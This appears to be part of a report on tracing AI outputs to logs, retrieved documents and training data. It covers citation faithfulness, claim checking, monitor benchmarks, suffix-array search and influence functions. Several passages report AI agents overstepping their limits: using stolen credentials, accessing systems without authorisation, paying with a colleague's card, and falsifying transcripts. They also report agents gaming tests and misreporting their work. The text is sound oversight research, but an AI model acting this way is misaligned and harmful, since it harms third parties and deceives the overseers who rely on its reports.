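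The agents analyzing the logs could also be too sympathetic to the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project and had given the change a harmless-sounding description. The analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have *overstated* the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

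GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no specific sign that it lied in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed. Using another developer's model for part of the reading would have provided a useful comparison, but OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model process its confidential transcripts.

The results also depended on the exact question given to a model. One automated search found that at least 20% of the agents had expressed interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier estimates with looser criteria were around 50%. A search for transcripts that agents had actually falsified missed some known cases. The investigators therefore treat both totals as likely underestimates.

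The investigators think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the AI agents' errors, but they also say an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in six days without AI. Their main findings rest on several kinds of evidence, including messages they could trace to both writers and readers. Individual stories they took from AI summaries are less certain, because they could not read every transcript closely enough to verify them.

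The investigation had limits that more reading could not have removed. The researchers could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly or run the internal model that about 95% of the agents used. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although the researchers say it disclosed any removal that mattered to their conclusions. Their agreement covered seven questions about this incident, but not whether it was part of a broader pattern.

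### Earlier warnings and later searches

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A month earlier, another team had seen an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. Staff had therefore seen the relevant logs twice before the attack, but OpenAI did not act on them in time.

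OpenAI has since begun reviewing past agent activity, which it expects to take months. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says the company has notified dozens of outside organisations. In one case, an agent researching public spending on medicines gained unauthorised access to an Australian health services portal on 18 June. OpenAI discovered the access on 11 August, 54 days later, and informed the Australian government on 10 September.

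In a separate incident on 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training reached a public chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into IP addresses. OpenAI then found other cases in which agents had reached outside services this way, including some that its monitoring had rated as less serious than it should have. In some alerts, the agent's failure to get information had counted as a sign that it had not reached the outside service, even though its requests had gone through. A search for outside contact therefore needs a different definition of a relevant log than a search for successful theft.

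Other cases came from ordinary research tasks. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* reports that an OpenAI agent used developer credentials it found online to get data from the US Census Bureau. The data was public, but the agent was not supposed to get it that way. A search limited to hacking evaluations, like Anthropic's in July, would not have covered such a task.

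METR has searched its own evaluations too. On 31 August, METR (2026) said an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed update. An outsider can't tell how much weight to give this result without knowing which runs METR scanned and what it searched for.

Public reports may omit some of what a developer knows. *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, a Reuters story in The Straits Times, says that OpenAI agents hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, and that OpenAI chose not to disclose this until Reuters reported it. A count based on published incidents therefore depends on what companies choose to disclose as well as what their searches find.

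Outside investigators can find cases that a developer has missed or kept private, but they may struggle to tell whose agent was responsible. Transluce found evidence that an agent, apparently from OpenAI, had tried and failed to hack a US Department of Education website. It also found activity involving other government systems, but said it could not clearly attribute some of it to OpenAI. Matching that activity to a particular agent run would require the developer's logs.

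## How do reviewers trace an output to its source documents?

Once a reviewer has the right log, they may still need to find out where a statement in it came from. In the earlier example of an assistant that offers refunds for 60 days, the reviewer can ask three questions, which can have different answers: which documents the assistant had in its context, which documents support the 60-day figure, and which document caused the assistant to state it.

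### A correct answer with the wrong citation

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, give an example from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up passages and gives them to a model along with the question. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, five passages and asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. They then copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", onto the end of passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4.

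The model was given both passages, but only passage 1 properly supports the answer. It is unclear whether either passage caused the model to name Ledger, since the answer may have come from its training. A reviewer who checks only whether the answer is true will miss the bad citation, and checking only the citation may lead a reviewer to conclude wrongly that the system had no good source.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement and *faithful* if the model relied on the document. A model can write an answer from memory and then attach a passage that happens to support it, which makes the citation correct but not faithful. Wallat and colleagues reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan got lower figures with their model, from 2.9% on questions about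 web pages to 14.8% on one set of Wikipedia questions. They counted every claim they tested, while the original method counted only cases in which the copied words reappeared in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan also checked how often the model would have cited the altered passage without the alteration. In one version of the test, they added words to a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage in 100% of cases without the added words and in 79% to 90% of cases with them, so the added words did not make it more likely to be cited.

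These experiments measure how easily a few matching words can attract a citation. Nobody normally adds such words, so the share of everyday citations that are unfaithful could be higher or lower. Training a model to answer correctly doesn't seem to make its citations much more faithful. Three search agents trained from the same Qwen model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better than the original, and the experiment was large enough to detect a difference of about seven percentage points.

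To find out what caused an answer, a reviewer can remove a document and run the model again. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, define the external source of an output as the piece of input to which the output's probability is most sensitive. One practical measure for a document *d* is

effect(*d*) = ln P(*y* | *x*, *E*) − ln P(*y* | *x*, *E* without *d*),

where *x* is the user's request, *y* is the output and *E* is the set of documents the model received. If removing *d* cuts the probability of the answer from 0.8 to 0.1, the effect is ln 8, or about 2.1. But if two documents state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, so the reviewer also has to try removing both. The test is harder with agents, because removing an early document can change every search that follows.

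### What to record while the system runs

The operator has to record the system's inputs when it runs, because a reviewer can't reliably reconstruct them later. Pang and colleagues describe a process for tracing an existing output that starts from the collected prompts and retrieved documents.

The record should include the text of each passage as the model received it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked mostly from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. It opened only 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). If a log contained only web addresses, a reviewer might assume the models had read all these pages in full.

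The record should also preserve the order of the passages, because a citation such as "[4]" identifies a passage only by its position in a list. The order can help explain why an agent ignored a relevant passage, such as one in the middle of a long list. An agent may search dozens of times, so the record should connect each list of results to the query and the step that produced it.

Documents also change. Suppose a company cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30 in June. In July, a reviewer checks a May answer that gave the period as 60 days, sees 30 in the current policy, and concludes that the assistant made up the figure. A stored copy of the old policy would prevent this mistake. Some operators may prefer to store a *hash*, a short code calculated from the document's text, because it takes up much less space. A hash can show that the document has changed, but reviewers can read the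 old text only if someone has archived it.

If several agents produce a report together, the log should keep what each one received and returned, because the final report alone would not be enough to find which agent introduced a mistake. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) looks for the responsible agent by sampling sentences from each agent in three open-source research systems. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), agents search a collection with terminal commands instead of a search index, so the log has to contain the commands and their output.

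### Checking an output claim by claim

Suppose an assistant writes, "You can return anything you bought online within 60 days, and return shipping is free." The checker, usually a language model, first splits this into claims: customers can return online purchases, they have 60 days to do so, and they pay nothing for return shipping. Each claim has to make sense by itself, because the next step is to search for passages about it using the word or embedding methods described earlier.

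The choice of documents to search determines what the check can establish. Searching only the cited document shows whether that document supports the claim. Searching everything the assistant retrieved shows whether it had found any support, and searching all the company's documents shows whether the company has any.

The checker then decides whether each passage supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. If the policy gives members 60 days and everyone else 30, it supports the claim that customers can return online purchases but contradicts the claim that they all have 60 days. If the policy doesn't mention shipping, it doesn't address a claim about shipping, which may still be true.

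Facts that a source contradicts should be labelled separately from facts it doesn't address, because the second group is often much larger. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) compared AI-written conclusions with Cochrane reviews, which are systematic reviews of medical evidence. In one test of OpenAI's o3-deep-research, the reviews supported 60.9% of the facts, contradicted 3.6%, and did neither for about 35%. If a checker labelled both the contradicted and the unaddressed facts "unsupported", only about a tenth of the facts on that list would be contradictions.

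Finally, the checker ranks the claims by how much they need a person's attention. The refund period claim comes first because the policy contradicts it and customers will act on it. The shipping claim comes next because it has no support and could be expensive if wrong.

The person should also read some claims that the checker marked as supported, because automated checkers make many mistakes. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that its own checker gave the correct verdict on 83.4% of claims from research reports, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier research agent and 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checking software. At that accuracy, the checker would give about eight wrong verdicts on a report with 50 claims.

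### How often do citations hold up?

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, who work at the consultancy PwC, had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with citations. For each citation, software fetched the page and checked that the link worked. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. Some of the results were:

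| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who clicks on a citation will almost always find a working page on the right topic, and may not check further. But many of the cited pages do not support the sentences that cite them. Some of these failures may not be the models' errors, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, when it may have been intended for only the last one.

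Other studies give very different figures. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that the citation directly after a claim supported it for only 30% to 46% of claims. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that accuracy on an older benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. The figures differ partly because the first study's range is a share of all claims in a response, while the older benchmark checks claims against the pages cited for them. A citation score therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers split the text and which claims they included.

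More searching can make citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers think the models mix up facts from different sources when they have too much material. Longer searches may also lead models to make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

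### How well do agents find evidence?

To measure how much evidence an agent misses, researchers need to know where all the evidence is, which is hardly possible on the open web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Its questions come from BrowseComp, a test whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. OpenAI's o3 model suggested web pages that supported each clue in a question, and 14 students spent more than 400 hours checking the pages and looking for missing ones. This left 830 questions with an average of 6.1 evidence documents each. The other documents are decoys on related topics.

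When the researchers used the whole question as the query, BM25 found 4.7% of the evidence documents in its top 100 results, while the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-8B found 47.7%. By writing its own queries and searching more than 20 times per question, GPT-5 found 61.7% of the evidence with BM25 and 79.0% with Qwen3. It answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with BM25 and 70.1% with Qwen3.

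GPT-4.1 answered 14.6% of the questions correctly when it searched with BM25, but 93.5% when the researchers gave it all the evidence documents. So its main difficulty was finding the evidence, not understanding it. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may search better.

The agents also didn't cite all the evidence they found. With Qwen3, GPT-5 retrieved 79.0% of the evidence documents but cited only 62.3%. A reviewer who opens only the cited pages will miss some of the evidence the agent retrieved, which is another reason to log everything it retrieves.

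Real collections may be harder to search than this one. When Chen and colleagues added about 9.7 million web pages, the share of evidence documents in Qwen3's top 100 fell from 47.7% to 37.6%. Some of the added pages may have contained useful unlabelled evidence, but adding the pages didn't improve the answers of the agents that searched with Qwen3.

### Searching for evidence against a claim

The main weakness of claim-by-claim checking is that searching for a claim tends to find text that agrees with it, because supporting text uses the same words. A direct denial may use them too, but much contrary evidence is an exception or a limit worded differently. For example, a search for "customers can return online purchases within 60 days" may find the refund policy but miss the sentence "all sale items are final" on another page, and the checker would then mark the claim as supported.

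The remedy is to search deliberately for contrary evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues do this for the main conclusions of research reports. One agent searches the cited documents for text that supports a conclusion, and a "skeptic" agent looks for text that limits or contradicts it. Software groups the evidence by topic so that a language model can compare findings on the same point. The model then scores the conclusion from 1 (matches the evidence) to 5 (fundamentally misleading).

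In one case, a report called one approach to image generation more promising than another and cited a paper on Emu3, a model that uses the favoured approach. In that paper, people preferred Emu3's images to those of its rival SDXL, but Emu3 scored lower on GenEval, a standard test. A checker that stopped at the first supporting passage would have missed the lower score.

Singha Roy and colleagues tested seven systems on four sets of questions. They found material overstatement (a score of 3 or more) in 85% to 93% of Gemini Deep Research's conclusions and 23% to 32% of Luna's. These figures may be too high, because in a sample, a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the scores of 3 or more. Two annotators also gave the same score only 58% of the time, so the exact level of overstatement is partly a matter of judgement.

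When Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their reports using the evidence from the two searches, their scores on expert-written criteria rose by 4.4 and 12.0 points, respectively. Revising with the full cited documents, which were five to ten times as long, did no better. However, the models received supporting and contrary evidence together, so the experiment doesn't show how much the skeptic agent contributed.

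The skeptic agent also searched only the documents the report cited. If a research agent cites only sources that support its conclusions, a reviewer has to search for contrary evidence in everything the agent retrieved, and sometimes in documents it didn't retrieve.

### Finding the decisions that need checking

Many of an agent's important choices never appear as claims in its final answer. For example, an agent might drop incomplete records from an analysis without telling the user. In October 2026, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, introduced AgentMonBench, which tests whether a monitor can point users to such decisions and to the evidence for them. It has three parts, each with 100 examples from software engineering:

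- *SpecGAP* removes several requirements from a program's specification. The monitor has to find what the program does that the specification no longer mentions.
- *SilentSwap* makes five changes to a program that contradict its specification but pass all the existing tests. The monitor has to find them.
- *FeedbackTrace* uses real coding sessions and cuts each one off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the agent's decision and cite the evidence.

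Sun and colleagues also propose organising the log into an Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph (EBG). For coding sessions, it uses fixed rules to group each user request with the agent's actions and response, then groups these by task. Every item has a reference to its place in the log. Building the graph doesn't require a language model.

On FeedbackTrace, eight models acting as monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions when they read the raw log, and in 37% to 61% with EBG. For three of the monitors, the average with the raw log fell from 67% on the shortest third of sessions to 42% on the longest third. EBG raised the average on the longest third by about 11 percentage points.

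The three monitors often failed even when they had the relevant evidence, so better retrieval would fix only some of the misses. In SpecGAP and SilentSwap, they already had the relevant code in their context in 69% to 81% of the failures that Sun and colleagues analysed. This was true of every failure in FeedbackTrace, partly because FeedbackTrace gives the monitor the whole session.

False alarms are also common. In a separate test on coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Luna with EBG flagged 94% of sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 84% of those that didn't. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, flagged 54% and 16%, respectively. If 50 of 1,000 sessions contained such a decision, GLM-5.3 would find 27 of them and raise 152 false alarms. FeedbackTrace's correct answers come from objections that users made, so it can't measure whether a monitor would find decisions that users never noticed.

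Sun and colleagues also added EBG to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and ran each of five research tasks once with EBG and once without. In one task, Codex without EBG reported that a connection to an outside service had passed all four checks. With EBG, it examined the records, found that the checks had reused a stored response and made no live request, and told the user that the connection remained unverified. It could correct the claim only because the log recorded where the response came from. Five pairs of runs are too few to show how often EBG would lead to such a correction.

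## How are training examples found by their text or meaning?

If nothing in the log or the retrieved documents explains why a model wrote something, the explanation may be in its training data. OLMo 2 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The simplest way to search training data is to look for the output's exact wording.

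### Finding a phrase in trillions of tokens

An inverted index is poorly suited to finding long phrases, because searching for "built for the 1962 World Fair" would mean comparing huge lists of the places where "for" and "the" occur. A *suffix array* instead sorts every position in the text by the text that follows it.

A suffix is everything from a given position to the end of the text. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, illustrate the idea with the string "aabaca", which has six suffixes. In alphabetical order, they are:

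| Row | Suffix | Starts at letter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 6 |
| 2 | aabaca | 1 |
| 3 | abaca | 2 |
| 4 | aca | 4 |
| 5 | baca | 3 |
| 6 | ca | 5 |

The suffix array is the right-hand column: 6, 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. The software stores only these numbers and the original text, since it can read any suffix from its starting position.

Suppose a reviewer searches for "ac". The software starts near the middle, at row 3. "Abaca" comes before "ac" alphabetically, so any match must be further down. The middle of the remaining rows is row 5, where "baca" comes after "ac", so any match must be in row 4. That row contains "aca", which begins with "ac", so the phrase occurs at letter 4. To count how many times "a" occurs, the software only has to find the first and last suffixes that begin with "a", because all four are together in rows 1 to 4.

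Each check halves the number of rows left, so a trillion rows take about 40 checks. On a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, Infini-gram counts a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. The main drawback is storage. The index takes up seven bytes per token, or about 32 terabytes for OLMo 2's training data, so operators keep it on disk. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a compressed alternative, the FM-index, which can also run from disk on machines with limited memory.

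### From an output to its training documents

A reviewer with a long response doesn't know which phrases to look up. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that automatically finds these phrases for OLMo models.

For each position in the response, OLMoTrace searches the suffix array once to find the longest phrase starting there that also occurs in the training data. In the example above, "abc" does not occur, but it would belong between rows 3 and 4. Because the rows are in alphabetical order, no other row can match more of its opening letters than these two do. It shares its first two letters with "abaca" and only its first with "aca", so the longest match is "ab". The system discards phrases that continue past the end of a sentence or line, that cut a word in half, or that are part of a longer match.

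Most of the remaining phrases are too ordinary to be interesting, so OLMoTrace multiplies the frequencies of each phrase's tokens in the training data and keeps the phrases with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the response. A phrase of five common tokens that each make up 2% of the data has a product of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A phrase of three rare tokens that each make up one in 100,000 has a product of 10⁻¹⁵, so it ranks higher despite being shorter. Liu and colleagues first tried keeping the longest phrases, but these led to less relevant documents.

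The system then retrieves up to ten documents for each phrase, choosing at random if there are more. Finally, it merges overlapping phrases and ranks the documents with BM25, using the user's prompt and the model's response as the query.

In a test on 98 conversations with responses averaging 458 tokens, finding the phrases and documents took 4.46 seconds on average. GPT-4o judged 63.3% of the top-ranked documents and 55.1% of the top five to be on the right topic. The rest contained the same words but were about something else or too general to be useful.

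### What a verbatim match shows

A match proves that the phrase was in the training data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not show that the matching document caused the output or supports what the output says.

In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and the system displayed ten documents containing those words. If the developer had removed any one of them before training, the model would probably still have written the same sentence. All ten documents could also be wrong, since websites often copy each other's mistakes.

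In another example, OLMo solved a math competition problem, and one line of its calculation appeared word for word in the data from the last stage of training. This match is weak evidence that the model was repeating a solution it had seen, because the line only calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten, and there are few ways to write that down. A long match with unusual wording would be stronger evidence, because it is less likely to be a coincidence.

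Finding no match is weak evidence too, because the model may have learned the content from a text and then reworded it.

### When the wording has changed

*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) tests how much rewording matters when searching for the source of computer code. Programmers and models often reuse code but rename its variables. To imitate this, the researchers replaced some of the repeated names in fragments of known programs with random strings, then searched 100,000 programs for the originals.

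They compared OLMoTrace with their own two-stage search. The first stage uses embeddings to select 100 candidates. The second cuts the code into overlapping five-character pieces, converts each piece into a number, and keeps the smallest of every four neighbouring numbers as "fingerprints". It then ranks the candidates by how many fingerprints they share with the fragment. The score is the average of 1/rank for the correct program, as a percentage, so a search would score 100 if it always ranked that program first and 50 if it always ranked it second.

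| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | Embeddings, then fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 tokens | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

Each new name interrupts a match, so a long fragment breaks into short phrases that occur in many programs, and OLMoTrace can't identify the source program. Renaming changes only some of the fingerprints, so the rest still match.

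The comparison is not quite even, because the two-stage scores appear to come from a test that applied the renaming procedure to only half the fragments. This probably doesn't explain such large gaps, since the two-stage search lost only four points on average when the researchers raised the chance of replacing each name from 10% to 60%. The researchers also used excerpts from real programs, whereas code that a model writes may differ from its sources in more than its names.

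*SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) searches ordinary prose using a suffix array and word embeddings. To search for "olympics gold medal", the software lists words similar to "olympics" and drops any that never occur in the collection. It then pairs each remaining word with words similar to "gold", and extends those pairs with words similar to "medal". At each step it drops combinations that never occur, which keeps their number manageable. On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. Yoneda and colleagues report that the method found benchmark questions in training data that existing methods had missed.

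Similar words can have different meanings, though. In one of the paper's examples, "gold medal" and "bronze medals" have a similarity of about 0.62. If a model named the wrong gold medalist, a reviewer would have to separate the documents about gold medals from those about bronze medals.

### Searching by meaning

Developers can search training data with BM25 or embeddings, as they would search logs. But an embedding search relies on similarity as measured by a separate network, and the model under review may group texts differently. A developer can instead run the output under review and the training texts through the model itself, then rank the texts by how similar their internal representations are to the output's. This takes much more computation than a word search, because processing all the training data again takes roughly a third as much computation as training on it did.

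Steerling-8B, a language model from Guide Labs, has representations with labels that people can understand. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers listed more than 33,000 concepts, then trained software to label text with them. The software labelled over a trillion tokens, chunk by chunk. The model has a layer of these concepts just before its output, so developers can calculate exactly how much each concept contributed to the score of each possible next word.

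For any group of words that Steerling writes, a reviewer can see which parts of the prompt and which concepts contributed to it, and can retrieve similar training data. If a concept seems to be causing a problem, the reviewer can weaken it without retraining the model.

The exact calculation connects concepts, but not training texts, to the output. A training text may involve the same concepts without having caused the model to produce that output. Similarity is therefore at best a proxy for influence, even when it is measured with the model's own representations. The approach also requires building the model this way from the start, so it can't be used on existing models of other kinds.

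A developer can put markers in the training data before training. If a marker later appears in an output, it identifies the source directly, but this works only for data that someone marked in advance. Pang and colleagues contrast markers with searching after the fact, which can only establish that a source is probable.

### Do the retrieved documents affect the model?

The most direct way to find out is to replace the documents and retrain the model. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rewriting History* with OLMo 2 models of one billion and seven billion parameters.

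They used copies of the models saved early in training and identified multiple-choice questions that each model had just learned to answer. For each question, they searched the most recent batch of training data, using the question and its correct answer as the query. They searched once with BM25 and once with Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), an embedding method from 2020. They replaced the top 1,000 documents for each question with low-scoring documents of similar length, then retrained the model from the copy saved before that batch. For comparison, they also retrained it on the original batch.

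| Model size and test | Accuracy with original data | BM25's documents replaced | DPR's documents replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Replacing the documents reduced accuracy in every case, so both methods found influential documents. BM25's documents had the larger effect every time, but they were longer on average, so replacing them changed about 1.6 to 1.8 times as many tokens. Relative to the share of tokens replaced, DPR's documents had the larger effect in four of the six cases, so it is unclear from these results which method is better at finding influential text, though GPT-5 judged BM25's documents relevant to the questions more often than DPR's.

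Accuracy also stayed well above the 25% to 28% of a simple baseline. The models may have learned some of the answers from earlier batches, from documents that neither search ranked highly, or by combining facts from several documents. Replacing more documents per question probably wouldn't have helped much, since going from 1,000 to 2,000 made little difference in early experiments.

Nadkarni and colleagues also tested facts that connect two names, such as Paris being the capital of France. Replacing the documents that mentioned both names reduced accuracy but left it at least 30 percentage points above the baseline. Replacing every document that mentioned either name stopped the models from learning the facts at all, but this broader search covered 17% to 44% of the documents, many of which probably had no effect on whether the models learned the facts.

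The method can also be used to study gender bias, which decreased in the models when the researchers changed the pronouns in documents that mentioned stereotypically male or female jobs. All these experiments cover short stretches of early training, so the effects on a finished model could differ. They also measure the combined effect of a set of documents, so a reviewer can't tell how much each one contributed. Influence functions are meant to estimate each document's contribution, but they don't always find better documents than BM25.

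### Searching reinforcement-learning episodes

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives scores, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an *episode*. The model writes the episodes itself, so they resemble logs more than web pages. To find out whether training taught a model to make excuses, a developer therefore needs a language model to read and classify the episodes, as in the search for refusals.

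Anthropic ran such a search to check whether training had encouraged the biased reasoning in its hacking incidents, especially Claude Mythos 5's insistence that it was in a simulation.

The classifier flagged an episode if the model recognised a constraint, reasoned to a convenient conclusion, and then acted against the constraint. For Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, it flagged about 2.5% to 3% of episodes throughout training. The rate fell from 4.1% to 2.1% for Mythos Preview and from 3.4% to 2.0% for Mythos 5.

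Anthropic then sorted the flagged Mythos 5 episodes by type. In 42.1% of them, the model reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. In another 18.6%, it invented a reason to give up. Only 0.5% involved the excuse that the situation wasn't real, which was the excuse that mattered most in the incident. If Anthropic flagged about 2% of all episodes, then about 0.01% of all episodes were of this type.

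A separate search targeted reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour that the model excused by calling its environment simulated, and found it in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes. The two searches used different definitions, so their figures need not agree, but the gap between them is a reason to search for a rare behaviour directly instead of relying on a category within a broader search.

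Most of these cases came from a subset of tasks in which the model operated a computer through its screen. Flaws in the environment made some tasks impossible, and the model tried things such as guessing passwords, making up data or resetting other people's accounts. In one episode, it paid with a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway.

To measure how common this was in certain computer and website tasks, Anthropic sampled episodes from families of related tasks and weighted the results by the number of episodes. An invented example shows why weighting is necessary. Suppose 10,000 of a million episodes are computer-use tasks. A reviewer reads 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other episodes, and finds 25 cases among the computer-use tasks and none among the others. The unweighted rate is 25 in 2,000, or 1.25%. But 25 cases in 1,000 computer-use tasks is 2.5%, which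 gives an estimate of 250 cases in all 10,000, or only 0.025% of the million episodes.

Even the weighted figure could be much too low. Finding no cases in 1,000 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean nearly 3,000 more cases among the other 990,000. False alarms could also make the estimate too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one episode in 10,000, those errors would account for two-fifths of a rate of 0.025%. Anthropic did not publish the classifier's false-alarm rate with its results.

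### What the search said about the cause

Anthropic did not find a single root cause. It reasoned that if training had rewarded biased reasoning, the behaviour should have become more common as training went on, which did not happen. This is reasonable evidence against a widespread effect, but a few flawed environments could still have rewarded the behaviour while others discouraged it, since an average over all episodes could hide both effects.

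How often a model showed the behaviour in training also did not reliably predict how it behaved afterwards. Late in training, Opus 5 excused bad behaviour as simulated in about 0.21% of the computer and website tasks, and Mythos 5 did so in 0.14%. But Opus 5 did much better when Anthropic later tested both models for biased reasoning. Anthropic says it is unclear how closely the mild cases in training relate to the severe case in the incident.

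Retraining was more informative, as it was for Nadkarni and colleagues. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its reinforcement learning and trained it with more "alignment environments", which include impossible tasks that reward the model for accepting failure. The copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from 5.2 to 2.8, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. The finished Mythos 5 scored 4.1.

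Anthropic had early versions of a few such environments when it originally trained Mythos 5, but chose to release a version trained without them. It now considers this a mistake that probably made the model less well aligned. Searching the training episodes could not have revealed this directly, because the useful examples were missing from them.

### Who can run these searches

Anyone can search OLMo 2's training data, because the Allen Institute for AI has published it. Repeating the experiments in *Rewriting History* also requires the order in which the model saw the data, copies of the model saved during training, and the state of the training software when each copy was saved. Nadkarni and colleagues chose OLMo because its developers provide all of these.

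The training data for most leading commercial models is private, so only their developers can search all of it. An outsider can search a public collection of web pages for a phrase that a closed model produced, but a match shows only that the phrase was on the web and that the developer might have collected it. Gurioli and colleagues treat access to training data as necessary for tracing code to its authors.

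Developers have some legitimate reasons for caution, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace can make personal information, copyrighted text and toxic material in the training data easier to find. But they also say the system works for any model if the organisation running it has the full training data, so a developer could run a search service without releasing the whole dataset. Users would see only short extracts, though they would have to trust the developer to index everything.

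Reinforcement-learning episodes are even harder for outsiders to examine because they exist only in the developer's records. Anthropic doesn't say whether METR's access for investigating the hacking incidents includes the training episodes. If METR can see them, it could take its own sample and check how often the classifier was wrong.

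## How are training examples ranked by their influence on a model?

A training example can resemble an output without having affected it. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes influence as a counterfactual question: how would the model's prediction change if its developer altered or removed a particular example? Leave-one-out retraining measures this directly by removing the example, training the model again and comparing the results, but testing a million examples this way would take a million training runs. An *influence function* instead estimates the change from the finished model. The method comes from 1970s statistics, and Koh and Liang revived it for neural networks in 2017.

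### From one example's weight to a score

A model's *loss* on a text is a number that is low when the model gives the text a high probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside the model) to make the average loss over all the training examples as low as possible. The *gradient* of the loss is a list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased.

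Suppose a developer gives one training example *z* a little extra weight, ε. Training now has to minimise

(1/*n*) Σᵢ L(*z*ᵢ, θ) + ε L(*z*, θ),

where θ stands for the parameters, *n* is the number of examples, and L(*z*, θ) is the loss on *z*. Before the change, the parameters were at a minimum, where the gradient of the average loss is zero. The extra weight adds ε*g*, where *g* is the gradient for *z*, so the parameters have to move until the total is zero again. If they move by a small amount Δθ, the gradient of the average loss changes by *H*Δθ. Here *H* is the *Hessian*, a table of how fast each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter moves. At the new minimum,

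*H*Δθ + ε*g* = 0, so Δθ = −ε*H*⁻¹*g*.

The query is the output under review. If *q* is the gradient of the model's loss on that output, the move changes the query loss by *q* · Δθ. Dividing by ε gives the influence function:

influence = −*q*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*.

A negative value means that extra weight on the example would lower the query loss, making the output more likely. Most methods reverse the sign so that the examples that most increased the output's likelihood score highest. Removing an example amounts to setting ε to −1/*n*.

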